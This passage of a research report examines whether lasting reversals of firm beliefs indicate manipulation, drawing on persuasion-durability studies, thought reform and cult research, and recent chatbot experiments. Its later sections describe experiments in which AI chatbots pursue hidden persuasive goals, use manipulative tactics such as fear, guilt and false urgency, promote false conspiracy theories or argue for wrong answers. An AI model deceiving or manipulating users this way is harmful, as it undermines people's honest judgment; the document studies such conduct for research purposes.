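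### Missing people and hidden reversals

All of these figures are less certain because some participants dropped out between measurements. The 2,782 people who returned in September 2026 were a little over two thirds of the original participants. Return rates were similar whether people had talked with AI or with a human, so the comparison between the two is probably fair. In the Waterloo study, 350 of the 632 original participants remained at eighteen weeks.

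Missing participants matter even more when researchers count lasting reversals. Suppose 100 people reverse a firm view after talking with a chatbot. Three months later, researchers reach 70 of them, and 35 still hold the new view. That is half of those reached, but the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 35%, if everyone missing has gone back to their old view, to 65%, if none of them has. The missing participants may well differ from the rest, since people whose lives a chatbot has severely disrupted might be the least likely to answer a survey about it.

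Researchers can cautiously assume that everyone missing from a follow-up has returned to their original view. When Lin and colleagues did this for the 16% of participants who did not come back, the persisting share fell from about a third to a quarter. Costello, Pennycook and Rand made the same assumption about their missing 14% and still found an effect of 12.7 points, compared with 16.8 immediately after the conversation.

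Even if nobody drops out, we can't tell from average retention how many reversals lasted. Suppose those 100 people had gone from 90 to 30, and three months later their average is 60, so retention is 50%. All 100 could have drifted back to 60, leaving no reversals, or 50 could have returned to 90 while 50 stayed at 30, leaving half of the reversals in place.

The same arithmetic makes the 1.9 points left in the UK experiments harder to dismiss. Among 1,000 people, an average of 1.9 points could mean that each moved about two points, or that about 32 people moved 60 points and stayed there while everyone else returned to where they started. At the ordinary rate of 1% to 2% over two years, perhaps four to eight people in 1,000 would lastingly change a given view in ten months, so 32 more would be a very large excess. Nothing published shows which possibility is nearer the truth, but the individual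 follow-up ratings could.

### How long human persuasion lasts

A retention of 14% after most of a year is higher than political advertising usually achieves. In a 2011 study, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized the timing of television advertisements for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas and found strong effects on voters' preferences that faded very quickly. Seth Hill and colleagues found in 2013 that most of the persuasive effect of advertising decayed quickly, though some of it lasted at least six weeks in the 2000 presidential campaign.

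The effects of deep canvassing last much longer. Instead of reciting arguments, canvassers ask people about their own experiences, listen without judging and share stories. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in Miami in 2015, using conversations of about ten minutes that encouraged voters to see things from the perspective of transgender people. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later. In experiments on other subjects, published in 2020, they found small effects that lasted at least four months. Conversations that included arguments about immigration but no exchange of stories had no effect on attitudes.

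*Deep canvassing using AI* describes an experiment with 1,111 American adults that tried to automate the method. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI-led conversation about immigration reduced prejudice by 0.13 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.15. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election, 30% to 40% of these effects remained. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found close to the same share for political arguments after a month, so the warmer style doesn't seem to have made the changes last noticeably longer.

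The proposed measurement would not settle whether a successful canvass was manipulative. If a voter who firmly opposed a nondiscrimination law came to support it after a ten-minute doorstep conversation, and still supported it three months later, that would be a lasting reversal. Even if people agree on how long the change lasted, some will think the canvasser manipulated her by appealing to her feelings, and others will think he got her to consider someone she had never thought about.

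### Careful thought and lasting change

Psychologists have long expected good reasoning to make a change of mind last. The best-known version of this idea is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. It distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people think hard about the merits of a case, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. Either route can shift a person's rating by the same amount at first. But according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the model predicts that people who think hard are more likely to stay persuaded.

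If the model is right, changes produced by flattery and borrowed authority should often fade, while a change produced by an argument the person has examined should last. That would count against treating a lasting reversal as more suspicious than a brief one.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand think their results fit the central route, because the AI mostly offered evidence and the effect barely faded in two months. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how carefully each person thought, so they rely partly on the effect's durability to support the explanation that is meant to account for it.

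The UK policy experiments are harder to interpret. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to scrutinize its claims than the slower human messages did. If so, the elaboration likelihood model might predict that the AI's effects would fade faster, but no such difference appeared. Perhaps participants scrutinized the AI's claims more than the speed suggests, or perhaps being able to reread a long message made up for it. The model could also be right, with a difference too small to detect given the wide confidence intervals.

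In a second experiment for the Waterloo thesis, people who remembered their conversation more vividly had changed their attitudes slightly more after a week, with a correlation of 0.12. How accurately they remembered the chatbot's argument made no difference. Reasoning could still have produced the change, because on Petty and Cacioppo's account what lasts is mainly a person's own thoughts about a message, and people can keep those after forgetting the message itself.

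The larger problem is that careful thought does not guarantee a fair process. If a chatbot invents a study linking a vegetarian diet to heart disease, a conscientious user may spend an hour thinking through what it means for her. The more carefully she reasons from it, the more firmly she may hold her conclusion. She also may not notice that the study is made up. In the UK experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So a lasting change would not reliably show that someone had good reasons for it, even if it reliably showed careful thought.

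### Compliance, identification and internalization

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, approached durability by asking what keeps a new opinion in place. In 1958 he distinguished three processes:

- Compliance is going along with someone to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. It lasts while that person is watching.
- Identification is adopting a view because it belongs to a relationship the person values. It lasts while the relationship does and remains on the person's mind.
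- Internalization is accepting a view because it fits the person's own values or helps solve a problem. It needs neither surveillance nor a relationship.

Kelman tested the theory on students at a Black college in the United States, just before the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. They heard a recorded speaker argue that some private Black colleges should remain all-Black whatever the court decided. When the speaker seemed to control the college's funding, students agreed mostly when they thought he would see their answers. When he was an appealing student leader, they agreed even in private, but less so a week or more later in a different setting. Agreement lasted best when he was an expert on the subject.

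Compliance can't explain all of the effects in the AI experiments. A participant in the UK study had no reason to please an anonymous chat partner ten months later, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers wanted to hear. Compliance could still explain part of the initial effect, including some of the part that had faded by the follow-up. A survey the next day, presented as coming from someone else, would help show how much, because compliance should disappear almost at once, while the effect should fade more gradually if people are forgetting the arguments.

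Identification is nearly impossible to study in a single conversation with a stranger, but it may matter most in ordinary use. The vegetarian talked to her chatbot every evening. If she still does three months later, her new diet may have lasted because the relationship has, and a follow-up survey would record a durable change. It would be better to measure her views again after several weeks without the chatbot. A similar consideration decided *Allcard v Skinner*, where Mary Allcard's acceptance of the gifts she had made counted for more once she had left the sisterhood.

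*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) gives a reason to take that precaution. Over four weeks, people judged whether information was true or false, with and without a persuasive AI's help. They did much better with the AI, but their accuracy on new items without it declined. The study tested a skill, and nobody has shown that convictions behave the same way. Still, a researcher who tested people only while they had the AI would have thought their own judgment had improved.

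A change that lasts without surveillance or a relationship is probably internalized, but Kelman's theory does not imply that it is the person's own. Internalization depends on the speaker being credible, and a dishonest speaker can be credible. For example, a chatbot might falsely claim to be a nutritionist and convince a woman who cares about her health that eating meat would improve it. Because the chatbot appealed to a value she really holds, her new view might last for decades after the chatbot is gone.

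### Views that persist and views that resist

Durability consists of persistence and resistance to challenge, and a view can persist without much resistance. Someone may hold a belief for years because nobody questions it, then give it up in the first serious discussion.

The AI studies have measured resistance much less often than persistence. Costello and colleagues found that a corrective conversation more than undid the conspiracy beliefs that an AI had just created, but those beliefs were only minutes old. In Miami, Broockman and Kalla exposed voters to opposing arguments during the follow-up period and found that the conversations had still increased support for a nondiscrimination law.

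A new view that survives a challenge isn't necessarily well founded. A woman may keep eating meat after reading the case against it because she weighed that case and found it weak, or because a chatbot convinced her that anyone who makes it is lying. She would get the same score for resistance either way, so her replies would be more informative than the score. When Wardle and colleagues studied the transcripts of Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment, they found believers dismissing the chatbot as too naive to doubt official sources, which let them avoid its evidence. An investigator could look for the same habit in people defending a view that an AI gave them.

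### What a lasting reversal adds

Counting only lasting reversals could make reversal a worse warning sign. Suppose, as before, that undue influence reverses 30 firm views in 1,000 and legitimate influence reverses 10, for a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that 20% of the undue reversals last three months, compared with 60% of the legitimate ones, as one might expect from the elaboration likelihood model. Six lasting reversals then remain in each group, so the ratio falls to 1 and a lasting reversal is not evidence for either kind of influence. Among the reversals that faded, 24 came from undue influence and 4 from legitimate influence, a ratio of 6, so the vegetarian who resumed the diet after a month would be the more suspicious case in this example.

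These percentages are invented. Undue reversals might last longer than honest ones if they rest on lies nobody corrects or on a relationship the user never leaves. No experiment has followed honest and manipulative reversals of firm views for long enough to find out.

How long a reversal lasts is much better evidence of how much it matters. If the vegetarian eats steak for a week and then stops, she may be embarrassed, but little in her life has changed. If she is still eating it after three years, she has spent those years acting against a conviction she had held for twenty, and if a chatbot tricked her into it, the wrong is greater. A regulator with thousands of reversals to investigate could reasonably start with the ones that lasted, because those would do the most damage if the influence was undue.

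## What happened to people converted under pressure from groups and captors?

People who adopted new beliefs under pressure from groups or captors usually didn't keep them, even when the pressure had been extreme. Testing this by experiment would be unethical, but researchers have studied real cases. In the early 1950s, Chinese Communist officials tried to break down their prisoners' deepest convictions and replace them, and American psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed some of the prisoners after their release. Later, researchers followed young people who had gone to a new religious movement's workshops.

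### American prisoners in Korea

During the Korean War, 36 captured American airmen publicly confessed to waging germ warfare. *On ‘modified human agents’* recounts that after the armistice in 1953, 21 American prisoners and one Briton chose to move to China rather than go home. Many people blamed "brainwashing", a word the journalist Edward Hunter had recently taken from a Chinese phrase.

The captors began with small requests. According to Global Dashboard's account of interviews by the army psychologist Edgar Schein, the captors would get a man to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and finally to share the list in a discussion group or on the radio. Most men collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them.

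*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) concludes that the captors were much better at controlling prisoners than at converting them. The captors broke up the prisoners' social structure so that the men could not support each other, which produced a lot of collaboration but little change in political belief.

Korean War Online's *Korean Service* lists 23 Americans who at first refused to go home, two of whom changed their minds within months. The 21 who stayed were about 5 in 1,000 of the roughly 4,400 Americans who survived captivity. Some may have feared punishment at home for collaborating, and most later left China.

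Prisoners on the other side made a similar choice in far greater numbers. According to *The Hijacked War*, two thirds of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan instead of returning to Communist China. These choices weren't necessarily conversions, because many of the men had served in Nationalist armies before the Communists won the civil war, and anti-Communist prisoners had used violence against those who wanted to go home. Without a record of what each man believed before his capture, nobody can say how many reversed a firm view.

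### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

China also arrested a small number of Western missionaries, business people and scholars, mostly in 1951, and held them for one to five years. It put them through a prison version of "thought reform", a program that it was applying to its own population. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 of these Westerners, most of them soon after their release. Lifton (1961), in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, divides the process into twelve steps, which fall roughly into five stages:

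1. Breakdown. Interrogators and cellmates tell the prisoner that he is a spy and only pretends to be a doctor or a priest. They chain him, keep him awake and make him denounce his friends, until he feels guilty without knowing what he has done and fears that he will be destroyed.
2. Leniency. An official suddenly treats him kindly and explains that he can save himself by confessing and reforming.
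3. Confession. He begins by inventing crimes. When the officials reject these, he learns to describe things he really did as crimes, so that a casual remark about approaching troops becomes espionage.
4. Re-education. He studies Communist doctrine with his cellmates and uses it to criticize his whole life. As he makes progress, they begin to accept him.
5. Rebirth and release. He makes a final confession that he at least partly believes, and China expels him to a world in which hardly anyone shares his new views.

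Some of the arguments were quite good. One instructor asked a priest whether people should serve others, and the priest said they should. The instructor then asked who had made the priest's bed at the mission, and the priest had to admit that a servant had. The instructor said nothing false and appealed to a value the priest really held, so someone who read only this exchange might take it for honest argument. It was coercive because the priest could not leave, and his captors had made it clear that his future depended on reforming.

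Fifteen of the 25 were openly confused about what they believed when Lifton met them. The others seemed to have been either converted or unaffected. Three or four years later, he learned about 21 of the 25. He considered only one of the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, a true convert, and he had heard of only one or two other converts among scores of released prisoners. Most of the people he followed up were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

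Lifton believed that thought reform had left unconscious traces in all of them, including guilt and a fear of falling under total control again. He had no comparison group, so these traces are hard to separate from the ordinary effects of years in a brutal prison. He also can't say much about how well the program worked on Chinese people. The 15 Chinese intellectuals he interviewed were mostly refugees, and many had left the mainland because they had reacted badly to the program.

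Schein and colleagues interviewed 15 American civilians who had been through the same prisons. They looked for people who had felt the full force of the program and had either changed or successfully resisted, so the proportions in their sample mean little. The kinds of change they found are more useful:

- Almost everyone had signed some sort of confession, often without any change in attitude.
- A very small number came home praising their captors in Communist jargon. Between a few weeks and a year later, they began to reconsider and to recognize that they had complied against their will.
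- Another very small group changed more deeply. They worried about the poor, rejected ambition and money, and criticized the American economic system. Their new outlook survived their return, but none of them had transferred their basic loyalty to the Communists.

The prisoners who changed most may not have held very firm views before. Schein and colleagues suggest that people who had not yet found a cause or a settled set of values were easier to influence, and that seeing even one act of Communist brutality before arrest could "inoculate" someone against influence. These are hypotheses from a few cases, but they fit the idea that firm views are hard to reverse, even in prison.

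This influence was clearly undue, yet only about one of Lifton's 25 prisoners showed a lasting reversal. Such reversals were apparently rare even under some of the harshest pressure on record. A lasting reversal could still be a warning sign if honest influence produces even fewer. But a low count of lasting reversals would be no evidence that an AI system treats people properly, since Chinese prisons would have had a low count too.

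### From a workshop to two years' membership

By the 1970s many parents in North America and Europe believed that new religious movements were brainwashing their children. Some hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped members and held them until they renounced their faith. The Unification Church, founded by Sun Myung Moon, attracted particular suspicion, and outsiders called its members "Moonies". Its recruiters invited young people to residential workshops, and those who joined the church often gave up their studies or jobs to work for it full-time.

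The sociologist Eileen Barker studied these workshops in Britain. According to British Religion in Numbers, her data include questionnaires from 224 members, 217 workshop participants and 1,621 workshop applicants. The table shows what happened to about 1,000 people who went to an overnight program in 1979.

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Attended an overnight program | 1,000 |
| Had any further involvement | About 100 |
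| Joined for more than a week | About 80 |
| Still members in 1981 | Fewer than 40 |

Nine in ten attenders did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. In *Religious Movements*, a review of the field, Barker (1986) argues from these results that mind control can't adequately explain membership.

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same when he gave questionnaires to about 100 guests at Unification Church workshops, which lasted up to three weeks. Around 70% left within the first two days, and about 9% eventually joined. Galanter compared those who joined with guests who stayed for most of the program and then went home. The two groups felt similarly close to the members and were similarly receptive to the church's beliefs, but those who joined had weaker ties to people outside. A questionnaire about belief at the end of the workshop would therefore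 have been a poor predictor of who joined.

Saul Levine, a psychiatrist in Canada, studied what he called "radical departures", in which young people from apparently ordinary families suddenly left them for intense groups. In his 1984 book of that name, he reported that more than nine in ten returned within about two years. Levine thought that many had used the group to separate from their parents and left when they needed it less. His conclusions rest on clinical interviews, which are weaker evidence than a count of everyone who attended a workshop. But although the departures looked very alarming to parents, who saw a son or daughter drop their plans, friends and opinions within weeks, nearly all of them ended without a deprogrammer.

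### The dispute over "brainwashing"

The psychologist Margaret Singer, who interviewed many former cult members, thought that Barker and her allies underestimated what the groups were doing. In *The process of brainwashing*, she argues that thought reform depends on keeping people unaware that anyone is manipulating them, and that a group can gain almost limitless control over them "for varying periods of time". In the Chinese prisons, by contrast, every prisoner knew that officials meant to change him.

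*Extreme Influence* says that in such a program, the group undermines a person's sense of self, surrounds her with organized peers, pressures her to conform, and controls her whole social environment so that her new behavior becomes stable. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* adds that members report on one another to the organization, which can then reward or punish them, and neither paper treats chains or beatings as necessary.

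The best evidence for this side is that recruiters often deceived people. Church members told Galanter that in the early 1970s, when recruitment was at its height, the church had recruited about half of its new American members through deception. Deception was usual in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the church found many of its recruits. People can hardly make an informed choice about an organization if they don't know it is the one they are visiting.

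In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop in northern California under a false identity. She expected to find brainwashing but found subtle methods of socialization instead, and they influenced her even though she knew where she was and had come to observe.

Barker's numbers are the best evidence on the other side, but they only rule out a technique that works on nearly everyone, which is what many newspapers and frightened parents imagined. A technique that works on a vulnerable few could still exist. Critics of Barker argue that keeping almost 4% of attenders for two years is a remarkable success compared with Billy Graham's evangelical rallies, where only about 1% of people came forward to commit themselves to Christ, and those who did then went home to their families and jobs. That comparison is loose, because many people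 at the rallies were already Christians and had less reason to come forward.

A better comparison group would be people who accepted an invitation to a workshop that was then canceled. Most people who agree to spend a weekend hearing about a new religion are probably already curious about religion, and some would have joined something anyway. Nobody ran that comparison, so the excess due to the workshops could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 40 in 1,000.

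Voluntary departures are similarly ambiguous. Barker's side takes them as a sign that members could still choose. Singer could reply that the control had worn off, since she allows that it lasts for varying periods. But then her theory is compatible with someone leaving after a week or staying for life, so the length of membership can't count as evidence for it.

Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, points out that brainwashing is a convenient explanation for almost everyone involved except the movement. It relieves parents and society of responsibility for a young person's decision to leave them. The explanation may still be true, but its convenience is a good reason to check former members' accounts.

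In 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected a report by a task force Singer had chaired, finding that it lacked scientific rigor. The board said it did not have enough information to take a position on the question itself. In 1990 a federal court in California excluded her testimony on the subject because scientists did not generally accept the theory as applied to religious groups.

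### Former members and current members

Much of the disagreement arose because researchers interviewed different people. According to Barker, supporters of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former ones, especially those whom deprogrammers had persuaded to leave. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned their old group much more strongly than people who had left on their own. They may have had worse experiences in the group, but they had also just spent days with someone who told them that it had controlled their minds.

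Samples of former members could also be narrow. Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed former members of 48 groups, but 44% of the respondents had belonged to the Unification Church, so the findings may be weak evidence about most of the other groups.

*Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979) describes interviews and tests with 50 current and former members. Some had returned to their group after deprogramming, so the reversals it produced did not always last. The study found no mental illness in the legal sense. All 50 had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, so they may have differed from members with no interest in it.

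Studies of current members have a different bias. They exclude people who regretted joining and left, and those who remain have good reason to describe their decision as free. A group may also choose which researchers to let in. Barker (2011) recalls that a church member approached her because he worried that another sociologist was relying on a disaffected former member and the media. She could not begin for about two years, and although a British research council funded the work, the church still had to agree to it.

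Barker's workshop figures largely avoid both problems, because she started with everyone who attended and then counted how many joined and how many stayed. A study of chatbot users would need to do the same to show how often reversals happen. Recruiting from a support group for people harmed by chatbots would overrepresent terrible reversals, and recruiting enthusiastic subscribers would overrepresent people who were delighted with their new views.

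### Conversion without coercion

People also convert suddenly and permanently when nobody has forced or tricked them. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), William James cites a survey of 100 evangelical church members on how long their conversions lasted. Most admitted to some backsliding, but only 6% had given up the faith that their conversion had confirmed. The survey would have missed most people who had abandoned religion altogether, since it covered only current members. Even so, it includes dozens of people whose conversions lasted, and a count of lasting reversals would include any who had started as firm unbelievers.

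In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a small religious group in California, which was in fact an early branch of the Unification Church. Their 1965 paper, "Becoming a World-Saver", identifies seven conditions that together led to conversion. Three concern the person beforehand: she has felt strain for a long time, she tends to look for religious solutions, and she has come to see herself as a seeker. The other four concern her encounter with the group:

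- She meets it at a turning point, such as losing a job or finishing college.
- She becomes close to one or more members.
- She has few ties to outsiders, or they don't object.
- She spends a lot of time with members, usually by moving in with them.

People who met all the conditions except the last, daily contact with members, tended to become what Lofland and Stark called "verbal converts", who professed the beliefs but did little for the group. Daily contact turned some of them into "total converts", who organized their lives around the group.

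None of the conditions on this list requires deception or threats, and most would also apply to someone who marries into a religious family. But several also make people vulnerable to undue influence. If a lonely woman who has just lost her job grows close to people who share a belief and then adopts it, those facts alone don't show whether they befriended her sincerely or used her loneliness to recruit her. The same is true if she grows attached to a chatbot, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

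Her own account may not help much. In the 1980s the sociologists David Snow and Richard Machalek argued that converts reinterpret their past in the light of their new beliefs. A man who was fairly content before he found God may come to remember those years as empty and sinful. They thought researchers should treat such stories as a sign of conversion rather than a record of what caused it. Barker notes that accounts of leaving a group also become more selective over time. She could sincerely say at 22 that she had found the truth, and at 25 that the group had taken away her ability to think.

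People also misremember much less important views, as Wolfe and Williams found when they asked students about spanking, and a convert has a new community that gives her a story about who she used to be.

### After people leave

The case of a Canadian teacher whom Lifton studied and calls Jane Darrow shows how much the timing of a test can matter. After more than four years in prison, she told reporters in Hong Kong that China had been right to arrest her. She had decided in advance not to mention that her captors had chained her, because she didn't want to help a hostile press attack them. As she crossed the border, she had received an encouraging letter from a friend who had left China earlier and publicly defended his own re-education.

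A survey of her views that day would have recorded a complete conversion. She then stayed with missionary friends of her family, who made her comfortable and didn't argue with her. In Canada, an older woman she loved listened to her story for many hours. Over the following years, she gradually stopped defending the prison.

Schein and colleagues describe a successful change of belief as having three stages. Pressure first "unfreezes" a person's existing beliefs. She then adopts new attitudes, which "refreeze" as she fits them into her personality and relationships. They predicted that released prisoners would keep their new values if they found people at home who shared them. Kelman's idea of identification, in which a view lasts as long as the relationship that supports it, implies much the same. Testing people while they are still with the group or captor cannot show whether they would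 keep their views without those surroundings.

Testing converts later is better, but the surroundings they return to also influence them. Lifton's colleagues reasonably asked him whether released prisoners went through a new course of "brainwashing" at home. Many of the priests went back to the Church, and some of the former cult members had undergone deprogramming. If a new belief disappears under these conditions, it may have depended on the old pressure, or the new pressure may have removed a belief that the person had sincerely adopted. Someone who converted freely might also give up her faith if her family refused to speak to her.

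Testing people after they are separated from the group or captor can show fairly well whether a change depends on continued contact, but it is weaker evidence of whether the influence was undue. The test would also mislead if it covered only people who had chosen to leave, because those who stay may be the ones the group has influenced most, or simply the ones who like it best.

This is easier to study with chatbots, because a user can stop for a while without leaving her home, friends or job. Researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of a group of willing users to give up the chatbot for several weeks, then survey everyone. If those who stopped were more likely to return to firm views they had reversed, continued contact was probably sustaining some of the new views. The vegetarian could take part without anyone arguing with her about meat.

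A few weeks might not be long enough, because some of Schein's subjects took up to a year to reconsider. The chatbot may also have changed her surroundings. If it encouraged her to drop her vegetarian friends and join an online group of enthusiastic meat-eaters, those people could reinforce her new view long after she stopped using the app.

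## Do reversals separate manipulation from honest argument?

Nobody could assign prisoners at random to coercion or honest argument, so the historical cases can't show which of the two reverses strongly held beliefs more often. Experiments with chatbots can come much closer to that comparison. In the largest study so far, instructing a chatbot to manipulate people made it use manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but it persuaded hardly any more people on questions of policy and finance.

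### Google DeepMind's flip metric

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave a rating from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated a real proposal, such as ending tax breaks for British private schools. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between a stronger supplement and a gentler one.

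The researchers then randomly gave each participant one of three things:

- Cards with information that favored one side.
- A conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- A conversation with the same model, which again had a hidden goal but also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

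Participants then gave a second rating. A participant flipped if their rating crossed the midpoint toward the side the cards or the chatbot favored, so only people who started on the other side could flip. For example, someone who rated a policy 40, read cards in its favor, and then rated it 75 would count as a flip.

Akbulut and colleagues report flips as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of flipping with a chatbot to the odds with the cards. In the policy experiments, 174 people flipped after reading the cards and 379 could have flipped but didn't, so the odds were 0.46. With the chatbot told to manipulate, 263 flipped and about 270 didn't, so the odds were roughly 0.97, a little over twice as high.

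| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped after reading cards | 31% (174 of 553) | 35% (153 of 435) | 46% (234 of 505) |
| Flipped with the chatbot that only had a hidden goal | 46% (232 of 508) | 62% (314 of 504) | 41% (197 of 484) |
| Flipped with the chatbot told to manipulate | 49% (263 of about 533) | 65% (327 of 502) | 55% (271 of 492) |
| Odds ratio against cards, hidden goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
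| Odds ratio against cards, told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |

The odds ratios show that the chatbots usually persuaded people more often than the cards did, but not whether manipulation was the reason. Comparing the two chatbots with each other is a better way to find that out.

Another language model checked every chatbot response in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. But with those instructions, the share of people who flipped rose only from 46% to 49% in policy and from 62% to 65% in finance, and both differences could easily be due to chance. In health it rose from 41% to 55%, a difference too large to put down to chance.

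These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. If the chatbot told to manipulate stands for undue influence and the other for legitimate influence, the ratio is 1.08 in policy, 1.05 in finance and 1.35 in health. An observer who initially thought undue influence was 10% likely would raise that to just under 11% after seeing a flip in policy, and to 13% after seeing one in health. Because of sampling error, the true ratio could be as high as about 1.2 in policy and 1.5 in health, but even then a flip would be very weak evidence.

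Participants' behavior was no more revealing. In the policy experiments, about 15% gave up part of a bonus to support the chatbot's side, whether or not the chatbot had instructions to manipulate them.

### How far the comparison goes

Neither chatbot was fully honest, because both hid their goals. If hiding a goal is itself unfair, the chatbot that represents legitimate influence in this estimate was partly manipulative, and the estimate may be too low. But the effect is probably limited. Even if a completely open chatbot would have flipped no more people than the cards did, the ratio would be about 1.6 in policy, 1.9 in finance and 1.2 in health, and a 10% suspicion of manipulation would rise to 17% at most.

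The manipulation was also fairly mild. About 70% of the responses from the chatbot told to manipulate contained none of the eight tactics, and the experiments lasted one conversation. A chatbot that tried to manipulate a lonely person every evening for a month could have a very different effect.

The health result is the best evidence that manipulation causes extra flips, but the instructions to manipulate may have worked partly by making the conversation livelier. Participants found the health chatbot without those instructions dull. They rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable (2.78 out of 5, compared with 3.32) than the one told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health topics may have made this version stick closely to the information it had. They checked for manipulative tactics only in the policy experiments, so it isn't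 clear how much more manipulative the instructions made the health chatbot.

Flips are also much easier to produce than reversals. The funds and supplements were fictional, so people who flipped on them abandoned preferences they had formed a few minutes earlier. The policy questions were real, but weakly held views counted as much as firm ones. Akbulut and colleagues aim to release their data, which would let others repeat the comparison using only people who started at 20 or below, or at 80 or above. Flip rates also differed between countries in all three subjects, so a likelihood ratio from one country may not hold in another.

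The chatbot tended to change fewer beliefs in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. Perhaps people dislike being made to feel guilty. Or the chatbot may have resorted to guilt when someone was already refusing to change their mind, in which case the guilt didn't cause the failure.

### True and false conclusions

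The eight tactics don't include simply stating a falsehood about the subject, as the vegetarian's chatbot would have done if it had invented a health scare. Costello and colleagues provide better evidence on deception. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, they had AI promote or debunk conspiracy theories. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so an AI arguing for one was nearly always leading people away from the truth.

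The ordinary version of GPT-4o, like the version without safeguards, moved belief about as far in both directions. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it promoted a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, moved belief by 16 to 25 points in either direction. GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against a theory when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

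In both the first and fourth experiments, however, large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory. If we use promoting a theory as a stand-in for deception and debunking one as a stand-in for honest argument, the first experiment's rates of changes of 40 points or more (7% for promoting, 16% for debunking) give a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. Seeing such a change should then lower a 10% estimated probability of deception to less than 5%.

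That calculation is rough, because the debunking AI was also free to lie, and about 12% of its claims in the first experiment were false. More importantly, it doesn't directly apply to firm views, since all the participants started out unsure.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates to answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and to say how sure they were. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Students were over 90% confident on average about the questions discussed in the first four conversations. In the first conversation, when the AI disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 57% of the time if it was arguing for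 the wrong one.

When students were unsure of their answers, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. This gives some support to the idea that firm views resist bad arguments better than weak views do. But it also makes the reversal of a firm view, if anything, a sign of good argument. The likelihood ratio here is 57/84, or about 0.68.

Firm views still gave limited protection. In another experiment, the AI argued against the correct answer that each student was most confident about, with an average confidence of 95%. It changed the minds of 42% of them, compared with 17% for a message that stated the wrong answer without an argument. These were reversals by most standards, and the AI caused them by arguing for something false. But they concerned puzzles, and a student who is certain about a physics problem has much less invested in it than a woman who has avoided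 meat for twenty years.

### Why evidence moves firm believers

The 2024 experiments on conspiracy believers found large changes in belief among people who started with firm views, but did not show which part of the conversation caused them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 participants, whose average belief in their chosen theory was about 81 out of 100.

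In the first experiment, the standard conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was about as large when the AI had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them (11.6 points), when it kept its answers to about half the usual length (13.8), and when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate (11.9). The only change that clearly weakened the effect was making the AI persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, which reduced belief by 3.8 points.

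The AI without evidence used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Among participants who started above the midpoint, 5.7% finished below it after these conversations, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, 23.1% crossed the midpoint after the standard conversation and 1.5% after an unrelated chat.

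Most participants began with strong beliefs, so these results are closer to a comparison of reversals than Akbulut and colleagues' flips are. They also suggest that a reversal is evidence against emotional pressure. If we knew only that an AI had used either evidence or appeals to feeling, a crossing would about triple the odds that it had used evidence. Stories might work better against a belief that depends less on facts, such as one about how to treat animals or immigrants.

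A reversal doesn't show that a chatbot avoided manipulation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand compared chatbots that used evidence with chatbots that didn't, but a skilled manipulator would use false evidence. In the promotion experiments, AI systems that used invented facts moved people about as far as those that used mostly true ones.

### People rarely notice false claims

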